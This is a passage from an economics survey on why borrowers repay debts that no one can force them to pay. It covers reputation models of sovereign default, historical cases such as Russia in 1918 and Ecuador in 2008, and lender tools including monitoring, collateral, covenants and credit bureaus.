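After its default, the country in the table pays a premium of 9.09 in good years and trusts the seller to pay it 20 in a lean year. Bulow and Rogoff assumed that a court would make the seller pay. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1995) assumes that no court can make anyone pay, as when both sides are governments. Under that assumption, the seller can keep the premium and not pay the 20, and it loses nothing by doing so because it earns no profit on these contracts. The country can foresee this, so it doesn't buy the contract.

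A country that has cheated its original lender might look for a new lender willing to pay first. Suppose a newcomer lends to the country, which then owes it 10 in the next good year. The original lender can offer to take the country back for a payment of 9. The country accepts and doesn't repay the newcomer. Kletzer and Wright described this strategy as cheating a cheater, and original lenders will follow it because it is profitable. Other lenders foresee this, so nobody lends to the country.

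The country therefore has to return to its first lender, which resumes lending only after the country makes a payment large enough to give the lender all the gain from starting again. This threat is more believable than permanent exclusion, under which the lender would also lose a profitable customer. It is also closer to the historical record as Kletzer and Wright saw it, in which defaults generally led to negotiation rather than a final break.

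In this setting lenders can support some debt, up to what the relationship is worth to the borrower. That much debt may not be enough to even out the country's income completely, no matter how patient both sides are.

Some ways of saving don't depend on anyone's promise, which weakens the argument. Bulow and Rogoff mentioned stockpiles of precious metals, which Kletzer and Wright's model excludes because nothing in it can be stored. But the country with alternating income could put 8 in its own vaults each good year and take it out in the next lean one. Even without interest, it would consume 112 in good years instead of 111.2. Kletzer and Wright's reply is more convincing for a country with irregular income, which needs someone else to share the risk of several lean years in a row.

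### When saving earns almost nothing

In *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt* (Hellwig and Lorenzoni, 2009), a defaulter can save but never borrow again, much as in Bulow and Rogoff's model. Unlike in that model, the interest rate is low enough to give borrowers a reason to repay.

As the table shows, the gain from defaulting depends on the interest rate. At 10% interest, the contract that pays 20 in a lean year costs 9.09. At zero interest it costs 10, the same amount the country would have paid its lenders. The country would then consume 110 in good years and 90 in lean ones whether or not it defaulted, so it would gain nothing by defaulting. Bulow and Rogoff's proof doesn't apply at zero interest because an income that continues forever then has no finite value.

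Hellwig and Lorenzoni proved that private borrowing of this kind can achieve the same outcomes as public debt not backed by taxes, or as a bubble, an asset people hold only because they expect others to accept it later. Lenders can keep renewing such debt as long as the interest rate stays low. If the rate rose to 10% for good, the country would again gain 0.91 a year by defaulting, and nothing would support the debt. Higher returns for savers everywhere can therefore make a borrower a bad risk.

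### Limits that change with the borrower's circumstances

The 220 in the first example was fixed, but a borrower's need for credit varies from year to year, and a sensible credit limit varies with it. Kehoe and Levine (1993), in *Debt-Constrained Asset Markets*, studied an economy in which people can sign contracts for every possible future event. Anyone who defaults loses access to these contracts and may lose some assets, but can still buy and sell goods day to day and keeps some income that nobody can seize. Everyone has full information, so no one can sign a contract they would want to break in some circumstance.

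The result is only partial insurance. To even out its income completely, the country in the table would have to pay 20 in good years and receive 20 in lean ones, consuming 100 every year. It would default rather than pay 20, so payments can't exceed about 10, even when a defaulter can't save at all. In *Efficiency, Equilibrium, and Asset Pricing with Risk of Default*, Alvarez and Jermann (2000) put this idea in the form of borrowing limits that depend on each person's situation. The limits prevent default, but people share less risk. Alvarez and Jermann also found that interest rates are lower in such an economy than in one where nobody can default. This may help explain Hellwig and Lorenzoni's low rates, since people who can't borrow all they want don't bid rates up.

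In all these models, the borrower is most tempted to default when it is doing well, because payments fall due in good years, when it has money and little immediate need of a lender. In one of Kletzer and Wright's examples, a country whose income is at its highest gains nothing from staying in the relationship, so the lender would bear the entire loss from a break.

In quantitative models of government debt, such as Arellano (2008), countries instead default in bad times. *The Twin Ds* (Na, Schmitt-Grohé and colleagues, 2018) finds that a government's best policy is to default during a contraction, because it can then use at home the money it would have sent abroad.

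Much of the difference comes from the loan contract. An ordinary loan requires the same payment in good years and lean ones. Suppose the country in the table owes a fixed 8, and future credit is worth 0.087 to it in either kind of year. In a good year, paying reduces its satisfaction by ln 120 − ln 112 = 0.069, so it pays. In a lean year, paying reduces it by ln 80 − ln 72 = 0.105, so it defaults. If the contract requires payment only in good years, any default must happen in a good year.

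Most government debt requires fixed payments, so defaults should be more common in bad times, and they are. Tomz and Wright examined 169 default episodes in a sample of 175 countries (reported in Aguiar and Amador 2013, *Sovereign Debt*). On average, output was only 1.6 percentage points below trend when a default began, and more than a third of the episodes began with output at or above trend. Many countries also fell below trend without defaulting. The defaults in good times may fit the idea that a borrower defaults when it needs its lenders least, but a new government or a large debt falling due could also explain them.

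Growth doesn't usually seem to make governments default. Aguiar and Amador reported that since the 1970s and 1980s, governments of fast-growing emerging economies have tended to pay down debt or build up assets abroad, while governments of slow-growing ones have borrowed more. A borrower that reduces its debt in good years needs its lenders less, but it also has less to gain by defaulting. Default is a danger when a borrower's alternatives improve while its debt is still large.

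## Governments that repay for years and then default

When a government loses an election or falls in a coup, its successor inherits the country's debts and a good repayment record built by earlier governments, whose intentions it may not share. The models so far assumed that a committed borrower stays committed forever. If a borrower can change without its lenders noticing, an old record becomes a less reliable guide to future repayment every year, and even a notorious defaulter has a chance to regain its reputation.

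### Why trust returns slowly

Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, studied this problem with taxes instead of loans. Each year, households decide whether to work, and then the government takes either a moderate tax or everything they have produced. A committed government always takes only the moderate tax, while an opportunistic one can do either. Occasionally one kind of government replaces the other, and households can't see it happen.

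For example, suppose it costs a household 60 to produce 100, and the tax is 20. The household gains 20 if the government takes only the tax and loses 60 if it seizes everything, so it is willing to work if the chance of seizure is at most 25%. Each year, a government of either kind has a 2% chance of being replaced by the other kind. An opportunistic government values revenue next year at 90% of the same revenue this year.

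An opportunistic government has to be unpredictable, because neither constant seizure nor constant restraint can last. If opportunistic governments seized everything whenever they could, hardly anyone would work in the year after a seizure. Restraint would then be the better choice, because there would be almost nothing to take and a single year of restraint would convince households that a committed government had arrived. If opportunistic governments always showed restraint, households would keep working whatever had happened before, so a government would lose nothing by seizing everything. The chance of a seizure has to be exactly 25%, so that households are indifferent between working and staying at home.

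After a seizure, households know that the government was opportunistic, so they begin the next year with only a 2% belief that it is committed. Each year of restraint then raises the belief according to

next belief = 0.02 + 0.96 × (belief ÷ 0.75).

The formula divides by 0.75, the chance of a year without a seizure, as Bayes' rule requires. The rest of the formula allows for an unseen change of government.

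| Years of restraint since the last seizure | Belief that the government is committed | Chance that an opportunistic government seizes | Overall chance of a seizure | Households working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 26% | 25% | 15% |
| 3 | 12% | 28% | 25% | 52% |
| 6 | 33% | 37% | 25% | 79% |
| 8 | 59% | 61% | 25% | 94% |
| 9 | 77% | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 98% | 100% | 2% | 100% |

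The number of households at work rises just fast enough to keep an opportunistic government indifferent between seizing what there is now and waiting for more. After nine years every household is working, so an opportunistic government has nothing more to gain by waiting and seizes what there is at once.

Phelan pointed out three ways this pattern resembles the behaviour of real governments. Governments that break their promises do so erratically, with stable years in between. Trust returns only gradually. And a government that has recently betrayed people is more likely to do it again. In the example, its chance of doing so is 25% each year, against 2% for a government with a long clean record, and only about 7.5% of countries get through the first nine years after a seizure without another.

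The result requires that the government's type can change, but the probability of change hardly matters. If the type were fixed, a patient opportunistic government would show restraint forever, and people would learn nothing about its type from its record. With even a tiny chance of replacement, it has to randomize between restraint and betrayal for a while after each betrayal. Phelan assumed, however, that everyone acts only on the current belief about the government's type, and showed that other patterns are possible when people can respond to more of the history. The model also doesn't account for trust falling before any betrayal, as it can when a government is heading for a budget crisis.

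### Borrowing as an honest government would

Amador and Phelan applied the idea to government debt in *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (2018 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2021). In their model, lenders expect a committed government to borrow a specific amount at each level of debt and interest, and would treat any other behaviour as proof that the government is opportunistic. An opportunistic government therefore borrows and repays just as a committed one would, until it defaults on all its debt at a random time. The default reveals that the government is opportunistic but brings no other penalty, and the country can borrow again immediately at a high interest rate. Bulow and Rogoff's argument would rule out all lending in this model if there were no chance that a committed government would later take over and repay.

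Write ρ for the lenders' belief that the government is committed. Each year an opportunistic government has a chance ε of giving way to a committed one, and a committed government has a chance δ of giving way to an opportunistic one. The default hazard, h, is the yearly rate at which an opportunistic government defaults. While the country keeps paying, the belief changes at a yearly rate of

ε(1 − ρ) − δρ + ρ(1 − ρ)h.

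The first term is the chance that an opportunistic government has just left, and the second is the chance that a committed one has. The third is what lenders learn from another year without a default. It is zero when h is zero, because both kinds of government then behave the same way.

Suppose ε is 1%, δ is 2%, the belief ρ is 50% and h is 0.28. The first term adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the belief, the second subtracts 1 and the third adds 7, so the belief is rising at 6.5 percentage points a year. Lenders face a default rate of (1 − ρ)h, or 14% a year, because only half of such governments are opportunistic.

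To find h, Amador and Phelan used the fact that an opportunistic government will default at random only if defaulting now and waiting are worth the same to it. They solved one version exactly, with bonds that pay interest for ever. Suppose the riskless interest rate is 1% and lenders expect a committed government to borrow like someone who discounts the future at 15% a year. The default rate that lenders face is then the difference, 14%, until the belief reaches 100%. The hazard for an opportunistic government is therefore

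h = 0.14 ÷ (1 − ρ).

| Years since the last default | Belief that the government is committed | Default hazard if it is opportunistic | Default rate that lenders face | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.14 | 14% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.15 | 14% | 11.7% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.17 | 14% | 9.3% |
| 15 | 38% | 0.23 | 14% | 6.6% |
| 20 | 73% | 0.52 | 14% | 4.0% |
| 22.6 or more | 100% | immediate default | 2% | 3.0% |

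An opportunistic government becomes more likely to default every year, yet lenders lend more cheaply, because the government is less and less likely to be opportunistic and the safer period is getting closer. After 22.6 years the hazard has risen without limit, so any government still paying must be committed. Amador and Phelan called this point the graduation date. Its formula, with g standing for 0.15 − 0.01 − δ, or 0.12, is

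T = ln(g ÷ ε) ÷ (g − ε) = ln 12 ÷ 0.11 = 22.6 years.

From then on, a longer record does not lower the interest rate. A country that has paid for 100 years borrows at 3%, the same rate as one that has paid for 23. The 2 points above the riskless rate cover the chance that an opportunistic government takes over this year and defaults at once, which lenders cannot predict from the record of earlier governments.

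In Amador and Phelan's example with more realistic debt, which lasts about five years, a country graduates about 31 years after its most recent default. In that time its debt climbs from nothing to 80% of its yearly income, while its interest rate falls from about 15% to 3%. The countries with the most debt therefore pay the lowest interest rates. Fewer than 10% of countries graduate without defaulting again, and because each default restarts the 31-year wait, graduation takes almost 200 years on average. After graduating, a country goes another 50 years on average before it defaults.

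The opportunistic governments in this model never make net repayments. They meet old payments out of new loans, and in the example they keep about 0.3% of national income each year. The committed governments that come later have to repay the debt. An opportunistic government defaults as soon as it can no longer collect this full surplus, even though lenders would still be giving it slightly more than it pays them. A country can therefore pay on time for decades without ever paying lenders more than it has received. Net repayment would be much better evidence of commitment, because in the model only a committed government makes it.

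An opportunistic government might default in any year, so each year without a default gives lenders some evidence that the government isn't opportunistic, unlike the trader's four repayments, which taught her lender nothing. The model requires an opportunistic government always to be exactly indifferent between defaulting and paying. It is hard to believe that real finance ministers are indifferent, but the model does explain why defaults are so loosely connected to the state of the economy.

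### How a crisis tests the record

Amador and Phelan also analyzed unexpected, permanent changes in the country's income. After a fall in income, lenders need more confidence in the government to justify the same debt. Suppose the belief is 38% but must now be 73% to justify the debt. An opportunistic government defaults immediately with a probability of 77%, so lenders face a 48% chance of default. If the country pays, the belief rises at once to 73%, a gain that took five quiet years in the table above.

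A rise in income has the opposite effect. The debt is now small relative to the country's reputation, and no government defaults until borrowing has caught up. Until then, lenders learn nothing from further payments, and if their belief is above its long-run average of one in three, it slowly falls. In Kletzer and Wright's model, the country was most tempted to leave when its income was high, but that high income was temporary, whereas a permanent rise lets a country borrow more in future.

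Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of lending to governments, proposes a similar account of how reputations change. Investors start out wary of new borrowers and treat them better as they become seasoned. After that, a country's reputation changes mainly when it does something investors didn't expect. Bond yields going back to the eighteenth century support the first part of this account, since unproven governments paid more than established ones. Diamond's model would also predict this, with no hidden change of type, so the yields alone can't show that investors reason as Tomz described.

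### Why a larger haircut costs more

Most defaults are partial, and creditors get something back. Cruces and Trebesch assembled data on 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries between 1970 and 2010. They found that larger haircuts, or creditor losses, were followed by higher interest rates and a longer wait before the country could borrow again, even though a government that cancels 75% of its debt has less left to pay than one that cancels 25%.

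Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Partial Default*, offered an explanation. Even a committed government sometimes has no choice but to impose a haircut, and lenders can't tell when that is so. They have to judge from the size of the haircut, using

belief after a haircut = ρθ ÷ [ρθ + (1 − ρ)α],

where θ is the yearly rate at which committed governments have to impose a haircut of that size and α is the rate at which opportunistic governments choose to.

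Suppose lenders initially believe there is a 50% chance that a government is committed to repaying. Misfortune forces committed governments into a 25% haircut at a rate of 0.5% a year and into a 75% haircut at the same rate. Opportunistic governments choose the small haircut at a rate of 0.75% a year and the large one at 4.5%. Lenders' belief that the government is committed then falls to 40% after a small haircut and to 10% after a large one.

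These rates are invented, but the difference between them follows from the government's incentives. If both haircuts did the same damage to its reputation, every opportunistic government would choose the larger one. If none chose the smaller one, lenders would take a small haircut as a sign of commitment, and an opportunistic government could then cancel a quarter of its debt and improve its reputation at the same time. Opportunistic governments must therefore use both, which they will do only if the larger haircut does enough extra damage to their reputation to offset the extra debt relief.

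After a haircut, lenders' belief about a country and the interest rate it pays return to what they were when it first owed the reduced amount. A country that owes 80 goes back to where it was at 60 after a 25% haircut, and to where it was at 20 after a 75% haircut. The graduation date hardly changes, at 30.9 years.

Reputation may not be the only reason for the pattern in Cruces and Trebesch's data. Governments in the deepest trouble probably impose the largest haircuts, and their troubles may continue. Amador and Phelan cited a model by Sunder-Plassmann in which governments bargain harder during recessions. These governments get larger haircuts and pay higher rates afterwards, even though lenders' opinion of their character doesn't change. Separating the two explanations would require comparing governments in the same economic position that imposed different haircuts, and there are few of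 those.

### Buying back a good name

A country whose government has become trustworthy may have to wait years before lenders realise it. In *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989), the first draft of an article that appeared in 1995, Cole, Dow and English asked whether the country could shorten the wait. In their model, a stable government expects to be in power long enough to enjoy future loans, while an unstable one expects to fall soon and cares mostly about the present. Lenders can't see which kind is in office or when it changes.

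One way for a country to regain access to credit after a default is to wait until lenders think a stable government may have taken office. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the other kind of government takes over. In the first year after a default, lenders believe there is a 10% chance that a stable government is in office, and in the following years 18%, 24%, 30% and 34%. If they need to be at least one-third sure before they lend, the country cannot borrow for four years. Lending then resumes at a high interest rate, which drops once the country has repaid a loan.

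A stable government can also distinguish itself from an unstable one by paying part of the old debt. Suppose access to credit is worth 40 a year to a government that repays, and 100 once to a government that borrows all it can and defaults. A stable government values money received a year from now at 0.9 of its present worth, and an unstable one values it at 0.3. If a payment today reopens the market next year, an unstable government will pay at most 0.3 × 100 = 30 for the chance to default again. A stable government expects to gain 40 every year from next year on, which is worth 360 to it today. A payment slightly above 30 is therefore enough, because only a stable government would make it.

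The payment also deters the stable government from defaulting. If it were below about 27, even that government would do better to default on every loan and then make the payment to return to the market. Lenders would then have no reason to lend to it, even though they knew it was stable.

Once governments can settle in this way, a government in default can no longer restore its reputation by waiting. However many years have passed, lenders conclude that it must be unstable, because a stable government would have paid by now. The size of the payment depends on what would deter an unstable government, not on what creditors have lost, so it doesn't grow with the unpaid interest.

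Peru and Honduras both defaulted in the nineteenth century and borrowed again within a few years of settling. Peru defaulted in 1826 on £1.8 million of bonds. It settled in 1849 by issuing new bonds at a low interest rate and cancelling part of the arrears, and four years later it borrowed £3 million. Honduras stopped paying in 1872 and 1873 and stayed in default for more than fifty years. In 1926 it agreed to pay £1.2 million over 30 years on liabilities of more than £30 million, and by 1928 it had a new loan of $1.5 million.

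American states are a better test because their foreign creditors had little power over them. Nine states defaulted in the early 1840s. British lenders could hardly have cut off one state's trade when goods could travel through another, and the British government refused to take up their cause. All but two of the states eventually made some provision for their debts, though often for less than the full amount. Pennsylvania's bonds, which had fallen to 33, were selling in London at 80 by 1849. Minnesota, which defaulted in 1860, settled in 1881 at fifty cents on the dollar and issued new bonds within a year. The defaults of the 1840s also hurt the federal government, which had always paid its debts but could not find buyers for its bonds in London in 1842.

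Cole and colleagues acknowledged cases that don't fit their explanation. Costa Rica settled in 1885 and paid for ten years without getting a new loan, then defaulted twice more. It borrowed again only in 1911, under a contract that let the bankers' representative collect its customs duties if it stopped paying. Most of the Latin American countries that defaulted in the 1930s had settled by the end of the 1950s, but settling does not seem to have enabled them to borrow from private lenders again.

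If old creditors can block new loans, as they do in Kletzer and Wright's model, governments would also be expected to settle before borrowing again even if settling signalled nothing about their character. The settlement would then show that the government wants a loan and can afford the fee. Creditors in the Minnesota case seem to have accepted rather little evidence of good character. Minnesota's legislature first repudiated the bonds and then barred any payment without a popular vote, and the state reached an agreement only after its highest court struck down the bar.

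### Serial defaulters and the loans they still get

Defaults are concentrated in countries that have defaulted before. Reinhart, Rogoff and Savastano described this pattern in their 2003 paper *Debt Intolerance*. They used the term for the trouble these countries have with debts that richer countries manage easily. They thought foreign debt was safe for some of these countries only up to about 15% of national income. A few countries leave the group after decades of repaying their debts, and Amador and Phelan suggested that Mexico, which has not defaulted since the 1980s, may be one of them.

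The models of hidden change reproduce this pattern, because in them a country that has recently defaulted pays more to borrow, can borrow less and is more likely to default again. But a persistent weakness, such as poor tax collection or dependence on one export, would also cause repeated defaults, and lenders would then be right to avoid the country whoever governed it. A past default could therefore be evidence of a government's unwillingness to repay, as in the models, or of its inability to do so.

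*Beyond Market Exclusion* (Graf von Luckner and Horn, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on what happens after a default. It draws on confidential World Bank records of 54,881 loans and bonds that public borrowers in 120 developing and emerging countries took from private foreign creditors between 1970 and 2020. The records identify 1,886 lending institutions, so they show which ones lent again after a default.

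Earlier studies had estimated that defaulters were typically shut out of credit markets for three to seven years. They relied on total flows of credit, in which a new loan from one bank doesn't show up if the country repays more to others in the same year. In data on individual loans, the median wait for new private credit was nine months, and about two-thirds of defaulters obtained it within a year, usually well before they had settled with their old creditors.

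Governments that defaulted still lost much of their access to credit. On average, more than half of a country's private creditors never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53% on average. The drop was largest in the fourth year, at about 90%, and credit took more than a decade to recover fully. The creditors who did lend tended to specialize in distressed countries, and the bond market stayed closed for a long time.

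| What happens after a default | Prediction | Loan records, 1970–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to credit | Eaton and Gersovitz: none, for ever | median wait of nine months |
| Order of events | Cole and colleagues: settlement first, then loans | most new lending starts before settlement |
| Amount of new credit | Amador and Phelan: small at first, growing for decades | down 53%, with recovery after more than ten years |
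| Interest rate | Amador and Phelan: much higher at first | moderately higher |

The evidence supports Amador and Phelan's assumption that a defaulter can borrow again at once, but it fits their interest rates less well. The rate in their main example starts at five times its eventual level, whereas actual borrowing costs rise only moderately after a default and the main change is a drop in the amount of credit. Graf von Luckner and Horn explained this with a model in which the country is left with a few specialised lenders and borrows less to avoid driving up the rate they charge. In their model, a government that has already lost most of its creditors also has less to lose by defaulting on the rest, which is another reason for serial default.

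The nine-month wait is also a problem for the simpler theory. Graf von Luckner and Horn calculated that, in standard models of government borrowing, such a short exclusion could not support the debts that countries actually owe. Permanently losing half of a country's creditors might support them, but they haven't yet shown this, because they used their model to illustrate the mechanism and didn't try to match the amounts. Their study is a working paper, and its figures leave out lending by governments and international institutions, which tend to lend more after a default when private creditors withdraw.

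### Russia in 1918 and Ecuador in 2008

Russia's default in 1918 looks like the work of an opportunistic government taking over. In February, three months after seizing power, the Bolsheviks annulled the tsars' foreign debts. Russia had kept paying through its war with Japan and the revolution of 1905, which in most of these models would have been strong evidence of commitment. But that evidence was about the tsarist government and gave lenders no information about whether the Bolsheviks would repay.

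Lenders knew exactly when the type had switched, however, but they held long-term bonds and could do nothing about it. Some kind of default was also likely under any government, because Russia had lost millions of men in the First World War, its economy was collapsing and its war debts were enormous. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* distinguishes excusable default, which lenders half expect in bad times and forgive, from repudiation, which they don't forgive. A tsarist or liberal government would probably have sought an excusable default. The change of regime therefore explains the refusal to acknowledge the debt at all better than it explains the failure to pay.

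Later events fit the idea of settlement as a signal rather well. Moscow settled with British bondholders in 1986. In 1996 it agreed to pay France $400 million for the tsarist bonds, a small fraction of what investors had lost, and that same year it sold its first international bond since the revolution. If the settlements were a signal, they were a poor guide to the years ahead, because Russia defaulted on its domestic debt in 1998.

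Ecuador is the clearer example of unwillingness to pay. President Rafael Correa took office in January 2007 and kept up payments on the country's foreign bonds for almost two years. In December 2008 he stopped paying, arguing that earlier governments had contracted the debt illegitimately. The default eventually covered about $3.2 billion of bonds. By many accounts the government had the money to pay, and in 2009 it bought back most of the bonds at about 35 cents on the dollar. Its default had lowered their price, so it profited from the buyback, as did the governments of the 1930s that Eaton and Gersovitz described.

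Correa's first two years of payments look like an opportunistic government behaving as a committed one would. But he had threatened not to pay during his election campaign, so investors didn't need to infer his type from his record. Oil prices may also explain the timing of the default. By December, the price of oil, Ecuador's main export, had fallen by more than two-thirds since July, and although the government could still pay, it might reasonably have doubted that it could for long. In Amador and Phelan's model, an opportunistic government is likely to default when a bad shock hits, so the collapse in oil prices and the president's intentions may both have been necessary.

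Ecuador did not sell another international bond until 2014, when it raised $2 billion at about 8%. In 2020 it had to restructure its debt again. That would count as serial default in any data set, although by 2020 Correa had left office, oil prices had fallen again and the country was in a pandemic.

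## What lenders rely on besides the record

Ecuador's bondholders knew in 2007 that the new president had threatened not to pay, but they had already lent the money. A good record affects only what lenders believe about a borrower. Lenders who want more protection have to change what the borrower stands to gain or lose, and so change at least one quantity in the repayment condition: amount due + outside option ≤ continuation value. Creditors of governments have sometimes hoped that sanctions would do this. Lenders to firms and households have more tools, all of which have drawbacks.

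### Watching what the borrower does

In Diamond's model of reputation, a firm can put its loan into a risky project, and lenders see only whether it has defaulted. *Monitoring and Reputation* adds a lender that can pay to monitor the firm. If this lender catches the firm choosing the risky project, it refuses the loan, and nobody lends to the firm again. Monitoring therefore lowers the firm's expected payoff from misbehaving, much as a worse outside option would. It also raises the amount borrowers must repay, because they have to cover the lender's monitoring costs.

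A little monitoring can be enough to make a new firm choose the safe project. In the earlier example, the safe project returned 1.4 and the risky one had an even chance of returning 2. A new firm owed 1.375, had a future worth 0.525 and chose to gamble. Suppose a bank can catch one gamble in ten, at a cost of 0.01 per loan. The firm now owes 1.388. Counting its future, the safe project is worth 0.538 to it and the gamble 0.512, so it chooses the safe one. Lenders would now make this first loan even if 20% of firms had a choice of projects, whereas without monitoring they would refuse if more than about 3% did.

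After one repayment, the same firm is careful even when no one monitors it, so it can stop paying a bank to do so and sell bonds to the public. Diamond expected many firms to follow this path. At any given time, the best-rated borrowers would rely on reputation alone and those in the middle would borrow from banks. Monitoring does less for the worst-rated, who have little future to lose. If the new firm's future were worth only 0.45, it would gamble even with the bank watching, and monitoring would only let the bank turn away the one gambler in ten that it caught.

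A good rating protects lenders less when interest rates rise. Suppose the riskless return goes from 1.1 to 1.15 and stays there. A firm with one clean repayment now owes 1.314 and has a future worth 0.486. Without monitoring, it would get 0.572 from the safe project and 0.586 from the gamble, so it would choose the gamble and has to go back to the bank. A fall in firms' expected profits has a similar effect. Banks then lend to safer customers on average, and the rates they charge rise by less than the riskless rate. Diamond noted that an observer might think bankers were slow to adjust their rates, or blame panic when banks refused loans to weaker firms. He didn't test these predictions of the model on data.

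New firms need monitoring most but can afford very little of it. If monitoring cost 0.02 per loan, the new firm in the example would owe the full 1.4 that the safe project returns.

Monitoring can also fail because it is too effective. Suppose the bank catches four gambles in ten, still at a cost of 0.01. This is enough to keep even a known gambler careful, so a bank will lend to one as long as it keeps monitoring. A firm that the bank catches loses this period's loan, but lenders now know that it has a safe project available. From then on it owes only 1.11 per loan, and its future is worth 0.677, compared with 0.525 with a clean record. The prospect of monitored loans later removes the penalty for being caught, so gambling is now worth 0.612, against 0.538 for the safe project.

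### Pledging an asset

A borrower that pledges collateral loses the asset if it defaults, so its outside option is worse. The borrower that would repay up to 220 without collateral will repay up to 275 if it pledges a van it values at 55, and the largest safe loan at 10% interest rises from 200 to 250. The van's auction price affects how much the lender recovers, but not the borrower's decision.

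Lukyanov (2023), in *Collateral and Reputation in a Model of Strategic Defaults*, argued that collateral and reputation can each make the other more useful, although a lender holding a valuable asset might be expected to care little about the borrower's character. In the model, a borrower with a steady income owns one asset whose price goes up and down. Lenders don't know whether he is committed or opportunistic. He can sell the asset or borrow against it, and he borrows because he is impatient.

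Neither the asset nor his reputation helps the borrower much on its own. If lenders know that he is opportunistic, the best loan he can get against the asset is worth exactly as much to him as selling it. If he has no asset, borrowing may not be worthwhile even if he is committed to repaying. Suppose lenders think there is a 70% chance that he is committed and expect him to default otherwise. They will lend him 70 if he promises to repay 100 in a year. If he values money a year from now at 0.8 of money today, repaying costs him the equivalent of 80 today, so he doesn't borrow. Lenders would have to put the chance that he is committed at 80% or more for him to borrow.

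If the borrower can pledge an asset, a lower belief is enough, provided the asset's value is neither too low nor too high relative to his income. The table applies Lukyanov's formula to this borrower, who again values later money at 0.8.

| Price of the asset | Belief needed before he borrows |
|---|---|
| No asset | 80% |
| Equal to one year's income | 72% |
| Twice his income | 52% |
| Four times his income | 66% |

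A borrower sells the asset if it is worth less than 0.6 times his income or more than about 4.1 times, because it doesn't help him at those values. If the asset is cheap, lenders recover little from it when he defaults, so they charge a lot for the loan. If it is expensive, even an opportunistic borrower will nearly always repay to keep it, so lenders learn almost nothing about him from his repayment.

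Lenders learn most about a borrower when the price of the asset he has pledged falls. Suppose he owes 100 and earns 50 a year. If the asset is worth more than 100, any borrower repays, since he can sell it and keep the difference. If it is worth less than 50, an opportunistic borrower always defaults, so a borrower who pays must be committed and can borrow cheaply afterwards. Between those prices, an opportunistic borrower defaults some of the time. A committed borrower may therefore pledge the asset partly because repaying in a slump would show lenders that he is committed.

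The model leaves out default by borrowers who are unable to repay, because incomes are certain and a committed borrower never borrows more than he can repay. Lukyanov also expected the result to be less clear-cut for borrowers who want to even out their spending from year to year.

Requiring collateral can give a lender information about a borrower before the loan begins. *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2026) studied loans that required a cash deposit. Riskier borrowers were less likely to take them. Among people who looked equally risky in the lender's data, those who accepted a deposit loan repaid more often, and the difference was largest among people who looked safest.

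Many people have no collateral to pledge, and those who do may lose it even though they meant to repay, as many borrowers did in the pawnshop trial. When the price of collateral collapses, the repayment condition fails for many borrowers at once, and lenders have to sell what they seize in a falling market. In Lukyanov's model, a wave of defaults typically comes after prices rise rapidly and then fall sharply.

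### Clauses tied to the borrower's present condition

A covenant is a clause in a loan contract that requires the borrower to do more than pay on time. In one version of Diamond's monitoring model, the lender lends first and can recall the loan if it detects that the borrower has chosen the risky project. The contract does this by raising the required repayment to the most that project could return, so the borrower gains nothing from choosing it.

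Real lenders can rarely see a gamble directly, so many contracts use financial ratios. A typical clause prohibits a company's debt from exceeding four times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and requires the company to report the ratio every quarter. A company that owes 400 and earns 120 complies, because its ratio is 3.3. If its earnings drop to 90, the ratio rises to 4.4 and the company is in breach, even if it has never missed a payment. The lender may then demand the whole 400 immediately, but it usually agrees to wait in return for a higher interest rate, a lower credit limit or restrictions on the company's spending.

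The covenant changes the date the amount is due. A lender that relied on the payment record would learn of the trouble only after a missed payment, when the money might already be gone. The ratio measures the borrower's condition this quarter, however long the borrower's payment record is.

Breaches of loan covenants are common. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that between 10 and 20% of listed American companies outside finance reported one in any given year from 1996 to 2008. Companies in breach soon cut investment, acquisitions, debt and payments to shareholders, and more of them replaced their chief executive. On average, their profits and share prices then improved. The changes coincided with new loan terms that restricted the companies further, which suggests that lenders helped cause them, although troubled companies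 might have cut back anyway.

A covenant restricts the borrower, and it can penalize a company for a bad quarter that had nothing to do with its conduct. It also depends on accounts that the borrower prepares. Its main weakness is that lenders agree to drop it when they compete for business. By the early 2020s, most large loans to heavily indebted American companies did not require the borrower to meet a financial ratio every quarter.

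### Sharing the record with other lenders

If a new lender doesn't check records, borrowers can default and still borrow again, which in the earlier example cut the largest safe loan from 200 to 150. A credit bureau can reverse this by collecting payment records from many lenders and sharing them with each, so that the new lender sees the default and refuses the loan. The bureau has to be able to identify the borrower, which is why fingerprinting mattered in Malawi.

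*Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment* (Brown and Zehnder, 2007) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants played borrowers and lenders in a market where nobody could enforce repayment. When each pair could deal only once, many borrowers defaulted, lenders stopped lending and the market nearly collapsed. A shared register of past repayments revived it. But when borrowers and lenders could choose to keep dealing with each other, repayment was high even without a register, because borrowers who defaulted risked losing the relationship. A credit bureau should therefore help most where borrowers can easily move from one lender to another.

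A shared record also makes mistakes and bad luck more harmful, because one default can lead every lender to refuse a borrower. Many countries require bureaus to delete defaults after some years. In 2012, Chile made its bureaus stop reporting defaults for 2.8 million people, about a fifth of its adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) worked out how the deletion changed the risk lenders could predict for each person. People who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more, and those who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The people made worse off were largely those without defaults, especially poorer people with short histories, because lenders could no longer tell them from the defaulters.

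In theory, deleting records can do better than this. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's *Memory and Markets* models a market in which sellers' quality changes over time and buyers leave feedback. When average quality is low, trade always breaks down in the end if records are kept indefinitely, but deleting them at the right time can keep it going. This is probably because a seller with an old bad mark can't find a buyer, and so can't show that it has improved. Welfare in the model is highest when good records are kept briefly and bad ones for a long time, but not for ever.

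The two results are compatible because Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo described a market that would otherwise close, while Chile's was working before the deletion. Chile also erased millions of records at once, including recent ones, rather than letting each default expire on schedule.

### Letting defaulters back in

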